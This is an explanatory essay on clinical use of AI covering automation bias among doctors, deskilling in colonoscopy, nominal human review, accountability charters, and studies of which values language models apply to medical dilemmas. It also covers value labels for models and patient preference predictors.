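Automation bias affects even doctors who have learned about AI's mistakes. In 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, while the other half received error-free ones.

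*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, where the gap was about twice the 11.6-point average.

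The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so it can't rule out that the course reduced the problem somewhat without preventing it.

Experience gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

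| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Doctors can't rely on feeling unsure to warn them that the software is wrong, either. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence did not rise and fall with the software's accuracy.

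People also follow bad advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. But a model can repeat its error in every hospital that uses it, so it can mislead more doctors than a mistaken colleague, who misleads only those who ask him.

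Warnings seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors in three. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain could be from about 1 to 14 points.

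### Starting from the machine's answer

A doctor who thinks for herself can still anchor, meaning she stays too close to the first number or suggestion she sees. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which radiology residents assessed breast images alongside an AI estimate of the cancer risk. They chose the right management in 84.0% of assessments when the estimate was sound and in 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Residents early in their training were affected most.

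The simulation can't separate residents who simply accepted the estimate from those who anchored on it, starting from the estimate and adjusting too little. Anchoring calls for a different remedy, in which the doctor forms her own view before she sees the output. *Augmentation or erosion?* favours this order but acknowledges that nobody has shown it improves patients' outcomes. It would also take longer, and a doctor can anchor on her own first impression too.

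### An option missing from the list

Suppose software advises the elderly patient with kidney failure, who would live 30 months with dialysis and 18 without. The software lists dialysis in hospital, worth 15 to her, and dialysis at home, worth 30 × 0.52 = 15.6 because she finds it slightly easier. It leaves out care without dialysis, worth 16.2. Her doctor could check both calculations, find them correct and recommend dialysis at home, although the software never listed the best option for her.

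Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in *Accountability for large language models in health care*, raise a similar concern about informed consent. When a language model chooses the order of the information or presents one treatment as the default, it determines what appears relevant, a judgement that used to be a clinician's responsibility.

The closest experimental evidence comes from breast screening. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the software failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This suggests that people may overlook what the software doesn't point out, but the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, and an unmarked tumour is not quite the same as a missing treatment option.

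### Too little time or power to refuse

Review is nominal when a person approves the machine's output without the time, information or power to reject it. Cigna's doctors, who reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused, lacked the time. A junior doctor may lack the power if she needs a senior colleague's permission to depart from a recommendation but not to follow it. The law can add to the pressure to follow the machine, because a doctor may be liable for rejecting correct advice as well as for following bad advice.

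Information is the least obvious of the three. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how reliable a model is across a whole population. Even a doctor with plenty of time and full authority would not have known how much weight to give an alert.

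When a doctor's review is nominal, her signature can also leave her responsible for a decision she had little chance to change. Mourão and Juliasse cite research showing that the person nearest to an automated system tends to be blamed when the wider system fails.

### Clinician, software or both

Doctors can also trust software too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through complex written cases using either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. Raters scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

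| Who worked on the cases | Median score |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% |
| Physicians with usual resources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The physicians in this trial made the final decisions, but they would have scored far higher if they had simply copied GPT-4's answers. Real patients would probably have been worse off because the decisions stayed human. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, anchored on their own first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

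Members of the public have the same difficulty. In a trial that Mourão and Juliasse cite, language models working alone identified the right medical conditions 94.9% of the time. People using the models identified the right conditions in fewer than 34.5% of responses, no better than people using other resources of their choice.

Later results are a little more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a second randomised trial of GPT-4, in which physicians received information about a patient in stages and performed modestly better with the model's help. The paper argues that the benefit depends on how AI fits into a doctor's work as well as on how good the model is.

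### Where AI support helps

AI has helped doctors more consistently with detection. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to find and remove adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark possible growths on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. In a study of collapsed lungs, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, AI raised emergency specialists' results on subtle cases by 42.6 points.

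*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that the difference depends on how easily a doctor can check the output. She can look at a marked growth and judge it herself, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Nobody has tested this directly, but the mammography studies are consistent with it. In the MASAI trial, where AI support improved sensitivity, the software marked suspicious areas, whereas radiologists in the experiment with the invented AI product saw a suggested grade.

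The two kinds of study also differ in how often the AI was wrong. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time alone, 85% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, their overall accuracy will be

0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 50% = 81.5%,

which is better than working alone. If researchers make it wrong in half the cases, the same doctors will be right only 67.5% of the time. The AI becomes harmful overall once it is wrong in more than about 29% of cases. So automation bias can be severe even where AI improves the average result, and the patients who receive the wrong advice bear the cost.

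### Losing the skill to disagree

To overrule software, a doctor has to be able to do the task without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced it in late 2021. Once AI was introduced, the equipment switched it on or off according to the date. In the examinations without AI, the 19 endoscopists, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

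When the AI was on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was no higher than their rate before they had AI, but about 3 points higher than their rate without it in the later period. Anyone who looked only at the later period would therefore conclude that AI had improved detection. Budzyń and colleagues wonder whether some earlier trials overstated the benefits of AI for this reason. Zhou replies that this is hard to establish without knowing whether the endoscopists in each trial had already used AI.

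The study was observational, so loss of skill is only one possible explanation for the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients also differed between the two periods, and adjusting for known differences may not have accounted for all of them. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

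*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The trial measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
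| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it, and neither group got significantly worse afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the group had gained over a year's practice by then, which could hide a loss. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

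### Why a weighing is harder to check

All these experiments had a standard for judging answers. In practice, a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may find out when a biopsy contradicts it or the patient gets worse, but no later test shows that software weighed survival against comfort wrongly.

Suppose the kidney software uses a utility of 0.7 for a month on dialysis, but the patient would have said 0.5. The software scores dialysis at 30 × 0.7 = 21 and care without it at 16.2, so it recommends dialysis. Her doctor agrees, and she lives for 30 months on dialysis, as predicted. Her records will show a successful treatment and an accurate forecast.

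She might say that she regrets it, but that evidence is hard to interpret. She never lived the 18 months without dialysis, so she can't compare the two outcomes. People also get used to treatments they had dreaded, or blame a reasonable choice when they were unlucky.

Users defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. If this is also true of value judgements, doctors may defer most where mistakes are hardest to notice. The traffic light from the ChatGPT-5.1 trial wouldn't solve this, because agreement among three other models could show that a value judgement is common but not that it suits the patient. Detection rates also wouldn't show whether doctors who relied on software for these judgements had become worse at asking patients what matters to them.

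The best check is for the doctor to ask the patient before treatment, but she can't ask about the 0.7 unless she knows it is there.

### Earned delegation

Mourão and Juliasse propose a standard called "earned delegation" for language models in healthcare. A hospital should let a model influence care only if it meets three conditions:

1. The evidence is in proportion to the stakes and comes from the setting where the hospital will use the model.
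2. Clinicians have the time, authority and support to question, reject or override the output.
3. Somebody has already accepted responsibility for each foreseeable kind of failure.

A model has to meet all three conditions, so strong evidence can't make up for nominal review. The first alone would exclude many current uses. Mourão and Juliasse cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, of which 1,048 used data from real patients and only 19 were prospective randomised trials.

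Hospitals would use an "accountability charter" to record how they meet the conditions. The charter would name the people responsible at the vendor, the hospital and the clinical department, and state what the model may not be used for and when the hospital must suspend it. If the vendor changed the model, the hospital would have to test it again.

To check that clinicians are really reviewing a model's recommendations, hospitals would monitor how long reviews take, how often clinicians override the model and whether they start to agree with almost everything. Agreement rates are hard to interpret, though. If a model is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 95% of the time, only slightly less often than a reviewer who approves everything without looking. A hospital could learn more by inserting a few wrong recommendations into a training exercise, as the trials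 did, and counting how many its clinicians catch.

The proposal is untested. Mourão and Juliasse developed it from existing research and regulations, without involving patients or frontline staff from poorer countries. They illustrate it with an imaginary triage chatbot.

### A breathing tube in intensive care

Suppose a 74-year-old woman with severe lung disease is in intensive care with pneumonia. She is awake and breathing through a mask attached to a machine, but she is tiring. Software recommends that doctors sedate her and put in a breathing tube. The alternative is to continue with the mask and keep her comfortable if it fails.

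| | Goes home | Needs permanent nursing care | Dies in hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breathing tube | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Mask only | 25% | 10% | 65% |

A doctor who saw only the survival rates, 60% against 35%, would probably approve the tube. But most of the extra survivors need permanent nursing care. Let going home be worth 1, death 0 and life in nursing care u, and take away 0.1 for the weeks on a ventilator. The two options are then worth

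0.30 + 0.30u − 0.10 with the tube,

0.25 + 0.10u with the mask.

The tube and the mask score equally when u is 0.25. If the software assumes that u is 0.6, the tube scores higher, at 0.38 to the mask's 0.31. If the woman would put u at 0.1, the mask scores higher, at 0.26 to the tube's 0.23. The doctor can therefore accept every probability in the table and still have good reason to reject the recommendation.

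To review it properly, she would need to see:

| What the reviewer needs | In this case |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence | How accurate the predictions have been for similar patients in this hospital, with this version of the software |
| All the options | The tube, the mask, and a trial of the tube with an agreed date to reconsider |
| Assumed values | 0.6 for life in nursing care, and a loss of 0.1 for the weeks on a ventilator |
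| What would reverse the advice | A value below 0.25 for life in nursing care |
| Power to refuse | Time to talk to the patient, and no extra permission needed to depart from the advice |
| Responsibility | The vendor for the predictions, a named hospital director for approving the default values, the doctor for asking the patient about hers |

Mourão and Juliasse don't include assumed values in their minimum contents for a charter, so a hospital would have to add them. The hospital could treat a value that the patient doesn't share as one of the foreseeable failures and make somebody responsible for it.

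With this information, the doctor can ask the woman how she would feel about never living at home again. The doctor doesn't need an exact number from her, only a good idea of whether it is well above or well below 0.25.

### The cost of checking

One objection to such a review is that it uses up the time AI was supposed to save. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in which patients used a chatbot before seeing the specialist. The average consultation fell from 4.41 minutes to 3.14, a saving of 76 seconds, which two minutes of extra checking would more than cancel.

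The researchers detected no difference between the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot and those of other doctors. They take this as strong evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But copying would be hard to detect if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway.

Review could take much more time in intensive care. If software made six recommendations a day for each of 20 patients, and each took five minutes to review, the unit would need ten hours of a doctor's time every day. Doctors would probably end up reviewing the recommendations in name only.

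Mourão and Juliasse accept lighter oversight for low-risk administrative tasks, and suggest that poorer health systems start with the cheapest parts of the charter and share the cost of audits. They have not estimated the cost of the full charter. An intensive care unit could also save time by fully reviewing only the recommendations that would change under values a reasonable patient might hold. If one in ten recommendations would change, the ten hours would fall to one, although somebody would still have to decide which values to test and check samples of the other recommendations.

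A hospital that can't spare even that hour could set the software to show the chances of each outcome without recommending anything. The doctor would still have to talk to the woman about the breathing tube, but that would be true without the software too.

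## Whose values do language models apply to clinical dilemmas?

In the breathing-tube example, a hospital could print the software's assumed value of 0.6 for life in nursing care next to its recommendation, but a large language model has no such number. The growth hormone case showed that a user can steer a model towards one party's values, but it didn't show which values the model applies when nobody steers it. Researchers have to infer those values from the model's recommendations across many dilemmas.

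### Inferring values from choices

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) describes VALUEPRISM, a test of which values language models apply to clinical dilemmas. It consists of 50 invented cases, each with two medically reasonable options and a reason why the decision can't wait. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from published ones. Physicians then rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed, sometimes because the answer depended more on medical evidence than on values. At least two physicians approved each of the remaining 50.

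The method has five steps:

1. Tag each option as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or neutral towards (0) each of the four principles of medical ethics.
2. For each principle, subtract the second option's tag from the first's.
3. Ask a person or a model to choose an option in every case, without showing the tags.
4. Find the four weights that best reproduce those choices.
5. Convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

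The result is a value profile, the relative weight that a person or model gives to competing values. The tags must show a trade-off between the options, because choosing an option that was better in every respect would reveal nothing about values.

One case asks whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily or discharge the patient. The hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. Suppose that discharge has the opposite tags:

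| Principle | Hold | Discharge | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beneficence | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Nonmaleficence | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Justice | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The method multiplies each difference by the weight on that principle and adds up the results. The total is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the hold:

log-odds = 2b + 2n − 2a − 2j,

where b, n, a and j are the weights on beneficence, nonmaleficence, autonomy and justice. Someone who cares most about preventing harm will tend to choose the hold, and someone who cares most about autonomy will tend to choose discharge. Working back from the published profiles, the formula gives the hold a 46% chance among the physicians as a group and a 76% chance with GPT-5.2. These figures show what the weights imply for such a case, not how anyone actually voted.

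### How often the answers varied

In January 2026, Chandak and colleagues put each case to 12 models ten times, telling them to answer as an experienced physician and pick one option. Twenty-five US physicians answered each case once.

The researchers measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers split evenly. The physicians' median was 0.855, which corresponds to a vote of 18 to 7. The median was 0 for 11 of the 12 models, so each of them gave the same recommendation every time in at least half of the cases. The models were about as consistent on the cases that divided the physicians as on the others.

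These two results aren't directly comparable, because one comes from 25 physicians answering once each and the other from a single model answering ten times. A physician asked the same question ten times might have been just as consistent. Agreement between pairs is a fairer comparison. Two physicians chose the same option in 38% to 82% of cases, depending on the pair, and two models did so in 60% to 92%. The models also differed from one another, though generally less than the physicians did.

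The models' written answers usually discussed the values on both sides before recommending one option. A patient who read a single answer could think the decision was close, even though the same model would almost always recommend the same option.

In a further test of three models, Chandak and colleagues reworded the phrases about values in each case. The models departed from their usual recommendation less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the phrases, so that a patient now preferred the other treatment, the figure rose to 23%. They take this as evidence that the models respond to values and not just to wording. But more than three quarters of the recommendations stayed the same even after the reversal, which may sometimes have been right because the rest of the case had not changed.

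### The weight on autonomy

The table shows the physicians' pooled profile and those of six models. Chandak and colleagues counted a model as within the physicians' range if its profile was no further from the pooled one than 95% of individual physicians' profiles were.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Within range? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled physicians | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | – |
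| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | Yes |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% | No |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% | No |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | No |

Eight of the 12 models were within the range, and the four outside it all gave autonomy far less weight than the pooled physicians did. Overall, the models' profiles varied about as much as the physicians' did, although a comparison with so few models could have missed a real difference.

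The finding that most models were within the range is only partly reassuring, because it concerns the overall distance from the pooled profile and not the direction of the difference. Individual physicians differed from that profile in many directions, but every model gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did. Half of the models gave it less than 16.7%, the lowest weight given by any individual physician.

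The range is also uncertain, because a profile based on one physician's 50 answers is partly noise, which probably makes the physicians look more varied than they are. A second statistical method, which allows for this, flagged the same four models. It also put four more outside the range, including Claude Opus 4.5, each with a probability of at least 88%.

American doctors may be unusual in how much weight they give autonomy, so none of this shows that the models give it too little. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard professor of biomedical informatics who worked on VALUEPRISM, runs the Human Values Project, which has put similar dilemmas to doctors around the world. In Harvard Gazette's *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans* (2026), he says that American doctors care much more about autonomy than doctors in East Asia, South America or Central Europe. On average, the AI models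 agreed more with doctors elsewhere than with those in the US.

This comes closest to a replication of the autonomy result, because it uses different doctors and dozens of other cases. But some of the same researchers worked on both, and an interview gives too little detail to check this result. If it is right, the same model could seem paternalistic in Boston and ordinary in Seoul.

### How far to trust the profiles

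The models had to choose between two options in each case, whereas a doctor facing the psychiatric case could talk to the patient again, call the family or ask a colleague. This restriction does not seem to explain the models' consistency, because 99% of answers still recommended one of the two options when the researchers dropped the instruction to choose.

The physicians were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres. They do not represent American doctors in general, and nobody asked any patients.

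The tags matter most because the calculation depends on them. Someone could reasonably argue, for example, that holding a psychiatric patient has little to do with justice. Eight physicians retagged the cases without seeing the original tags, and pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time on average. They usually disagreed about whether an option affected a principle at all, and less often about the direction of the effect.

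With the new tags, the top-ranked value changed for 6 of the 12 models, and the full ranking of the four values changed for 10. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. The claim that GPT-5.2 was further from these physicians than Gemini 3 Pro is therefore safer than the claim that beneficence ranks first for GPT-5.2.

OpenAI funded part of the research, but there is no obvious sign that this helped its model, since GPT-5.2 was the furthest from the physicians.

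Profiles also go out of date when a company updates its model. In July 2026, the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. Its weight on autonomy was 12.0%, about twice that of GPT-5.2, and its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. It was just inside the physicians' range. A hospital that switched from GPT-5.2 to the later model might not have noticed the change in advice.

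### When the patient states her values

A model's default values would matter less if patients could easily change its advice by saying what they want. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether they can in a small pilot with four models and two cases. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

Basu gave each model both cases with no stated preference, and then with each of 12 stated preferences, such as valuing quality of life over length of life, for a total of 104 trials. The models had to recommend a course of action and rate how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

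Every usable answer to a patient with a stated preference included a statement that the patient's values had been acknowledged. But the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model, or 13% to 27% of the 4-point maximum. The paper also gives this figure as 3% to 7%, which does not match its own index and seems to result from dividing by 4 twice.

Acknowledging the values was easy, because the models were instructed to integrate them and had to state on the answer form whether they had. The size of the shift is harder to interpret, partly because Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated their default advice at 2. A patient who wanted gentler treatment could therefore move it by only one point, or 25% of the maximum shift. The average also includes statements that should not affect aggressiveness, such as wanting to hear all the options. Statements about risk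 moved the ratings more, by about 1.2 points.

It is also unclear how far the advice should have moved, since most doctors would want to rule out a heart attack in a patient with chest discomfort, even one who preferred natural remedies. The direction of the shift is more informative. Basu had predicted it for eight of the statements. DeepSeek-R1's advice moved as predicted for all eight, GPT-5.2's and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's for six each, and Gemini 3 Pro's for five.

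The pilot can't establish how well any of these models follows a patient's wishes, because it used only two cases, ran each once and relied on the models' own ratings. It does show why a model's mention of the patient's values is poor evidence that those values changed its recommendation. A doctor can check by asking the same question with the opposite preference. If the advice stays the same, either the medical facts justify it regardless of the preference or the model isn't giving the preference enough weight. She can then ask which facts would justify the same advice in both cases.

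Basu also tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive. Telling it to list the patient's values first did not help. Having it score each treatment against several criteria, or report its own default values, raised the number of shifts in the predicted direction from four out of eight to five, but one extra shift in a single case could easily be chance.

Hospitals can also write values into the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten freely available models, comparing each of three sets of instructions with a plain prompt. Other models graded the answers from 0 to 2 on each of the four principles. Instructions based on the World Health Organization's guidance produced the best overall scores for eight of the ten models on clinical dilemmas. They raised one model's autonomy score from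 1.41 to 1.70, but lowered Llama-3-8B's from 1.52 to 1.26 and also reduced its scores on the other three principles.

The grades mainly reflect how well an answer addresses each principle, not which principle it puts first when two conflict, so they can't confirm or refute the VALUEPRISM profiles. But they suggest that a hospital should test its instructions on the exact model it plans to use.

### One model in many clinics

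Some individual doctors in VALUEPRISM had more extreme value profiles than any model, including one who gave autonomy 81% of the weight. But that physician advises a limited number of patients, who can ask for a second opinion, while a popular model could give the same advice in thousands of clinics at once.

Suppose 1,000 patients must each choose between aggressive treatment and comfort care. By their own values, 600 would be better off with aggressive treatment and 400 with comfort care. If doctors recommend each option half the time without regard to the patient's values, about 500 patients will get advice that suits them. If a model always recommends aggressive treatment, 600 will.

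So the model does better on average, but it gives the wrong advice to all 400 patients who would prefer comfort care, and asking it again won't help them. The doctors would give about 200 of those 400 suitable advice the first time, and each of the others would have a 50% chance of getting it from a second doctor.

Chandak and colleagues call this risk a deployment monoculture. It can arise even when the models on the market differ because, as Kohane points out, an organisation typically picks one. Routine decisions can also pose these dilemmas. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) examines common hospital decisions that have no single correct answer, such as whether to transfuse a patient whose haemoglobin is borderline. A slight lean towards transfusion in a widely used model could affect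 many people.

Consistency can also be fair. Two patients with the same illness and wishes should get the same advice, but at present their advice may depend on which doctor is on duty. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which doctors' beliefs about the right treatment predicted regional differences in US healthcare spending better than patients' preferences did. A single model is also easier to inspect than thousands of doctors, and its developer can correct a bad default for everyone at once.

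This reply is convincing for ranking patients on a transplant list, but weaker for treatment choices that mainly affect one person. Two patients with the same illness but different values are not alike in the way that matters, so giving them the same advice treats one of them badly. There, a fair model would be consistent in asking patients about their values and would let its recommendation vary with the answers. (If a patient can't answer, someone has to work out what she would have wanted.)

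### Value labels

Kohane and colleagues have proposed that clinical AI should carry a "Values In the Model" label, a little like the nutrition label on food. According to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, they published the proposal in *NEJM AI* as part of a project on responsible AI in healthcare.

*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* gives the example of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. Software shaped by a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI, while software tuned by an insurer recommends waiting. A doctor could defend either recommendation, so the man may not realise that someone else's finances influenced the one he received.

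The developer would supply part of the label by disclosing whether anyone had designed or tuned the system to serve a particular interest. The rest would come from testing the system on a large library of dilemmas that patients, clinicians, insurers and others had also answered. The label could then show, for example, that a system usually agrees with most insurers but not with most patients. Testers would have to keep replacing the dilemmas, because published ones are likely to end up in developers' training data.

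The developer's disclosures seem more useful than the tested profile. The profile can change with the tags, but whether an insurer tuned the software is a matter of fact. A hospital can also act on the disclosures when choosing software, which is harder for a doctor to do during a consultation.

The tested half would be more reliable if it listed a model's choices instead of its rankings. After the physicians changed the tags, the label "puts beneficence first" could have become wrong for half of the models in VALUEPRISM, while "recommended an involuntary hold in nine of ten cases like this one" would have stayed true. A doctor would also find the second label easier to understand.

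Even then, one label per model would not be enough. In Basu's pilot, GPT-5.2 rated its default advice at 4 for the heart patient and 3 for the cancer patient, so a label might need separate entries for different fields of medicine. GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed a different label from GPT-5.2, and a hospital's own instructions could make either label inaccurate. The label should therefore describe the product as the hospital has set it up, and someone should retest the product after every update. Basu notes that, according to the proposal, no existing organisation has the mix of expertise to run such a scheme.

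Labelling an AI system does not make it lawful. Susan Wolf, a legal scholar who co-wrote the proposal, argues in the University of Minnesota's *Use of AI in Healthcare Decisions Could Violate Patient Rights* that AI systems must also be checked against patients' established rights. It would still be wrong for software to override a patient's valid refusal of treatment, even if it were openly labelled as giving autonomy little weight and most doctors agreed with it.

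### Panels of models

A hospital could also consult several models. Chandak and colleagues suggest that a panel might expose doctors to a wider range of values, but they leave open whether combining the models would produce better advice. Running several models costs more and takes longer.

The effect of consulting several models depends on how the hospital uses their answers. Suppose it follows the majority of a panel of five models, and in the psychiatric case three recommend the hold and two recommend discharge. If each model nearly always gives the same answer, the panel will recommend the hold for nearly every similar patient. The five models then act as one consistent adviser, whose values depend on which models the hospital included.

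Voting also can't correct a lean that the models share. All 12 models in VALUEPRISM gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did, so every member of a panel drawn from them would lean the same way.

Panels may still be good at grading. Yang and colleagues found that the average grade from several models matched human ratings better than a single model's grade. Averaging can cancel out individual errors in grading because the models all apply the same written criteria. But when two models disagree about an involuntary hold because they weigh harm and autonomy differently, there may be no error to cancel.

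A panel of models would be more useful if it showed the doctor both recommendations and the main reason for each. If the models split three to two, she would learn that the decision may depend on values and that she should ask the patient about them. She would learn less from a unanimous panel, because models can agree on a case that divides physicians. She would still need to ask the patient whenever a reasonable person might choose the other option.

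## Should AI predict what a patient who cannot speak would want?

In the breathing-tube example, the doctor could learn what mattered most to the woman by asking how she would feel about never living at home again. If she were unconscious, someone would have to work out what she would want without asking her. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* reports that about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when an important decision has to be made. Most people have not written an advance directive, a document that records their wishes in case they lose that capacity, and existing directives often don't cover what has happened.

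When a patient cannot speak, a surrogate, usually a close relative, decides for them. In many countries the surrogate is supposed to use substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. When nobody can tell what that is, the usual fallback is the patient's best interests.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into the question of what the patient would have decided if she could, and the claim that doctors ought to follow the answer. How much a patient minds living in a nursing home is a value judgement when she makes it herself. But when someone else tries to work out her answer, her values become a fact to estimate from evidence, like her chance of survival. A rule that leaves estimates to machines and values to people therefore doesn't settle who should estimate a patient's values.

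### How often families are right

Researchers test surrogates by asking people who can still speak for themselves which treatment they would want for a hypothetical illness, then asking the surrogates to predict the answers. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues published a systematic review of such studies, which is still the standard source. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites it as finding that accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, even among close relatives.

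Surrogates are clearly more accurate than a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Some supporters of AI prediction describe surrogates as hardly better than chance, which is too harsh if chance means a coin toss. But a coin toss is a low standard. If 70% of the people in a study would refuse a treatment, someone who had never met any of them could be right 70% of the time by always predicting refusal.

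Hospitals can also fail patients who have made their wishes clear. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes for end-of-life care matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. Better predictions would not help if nobody recorded or followed them.

### Predicting from similar people

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a model that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Researchers would ask a large, representative sample of the public what they would want in various medical situations, and record facts such as their age, gender and insurance status. An algorithm would learn how these facts correlate with the answers, and doctors could then enter the same facts about an incapacitated patient to get a prediction.

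*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Rid and Wendler's predictor might show that most young women with a similar background would not want it to continue.

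*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025), published in *NEJM AI*, reports the first proof of concept for such predictions. The researchers used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing to train three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The first model used demographic facts, the second used the kind of data in hospitals' electronic records, and the third added richer information about each person's preferences.

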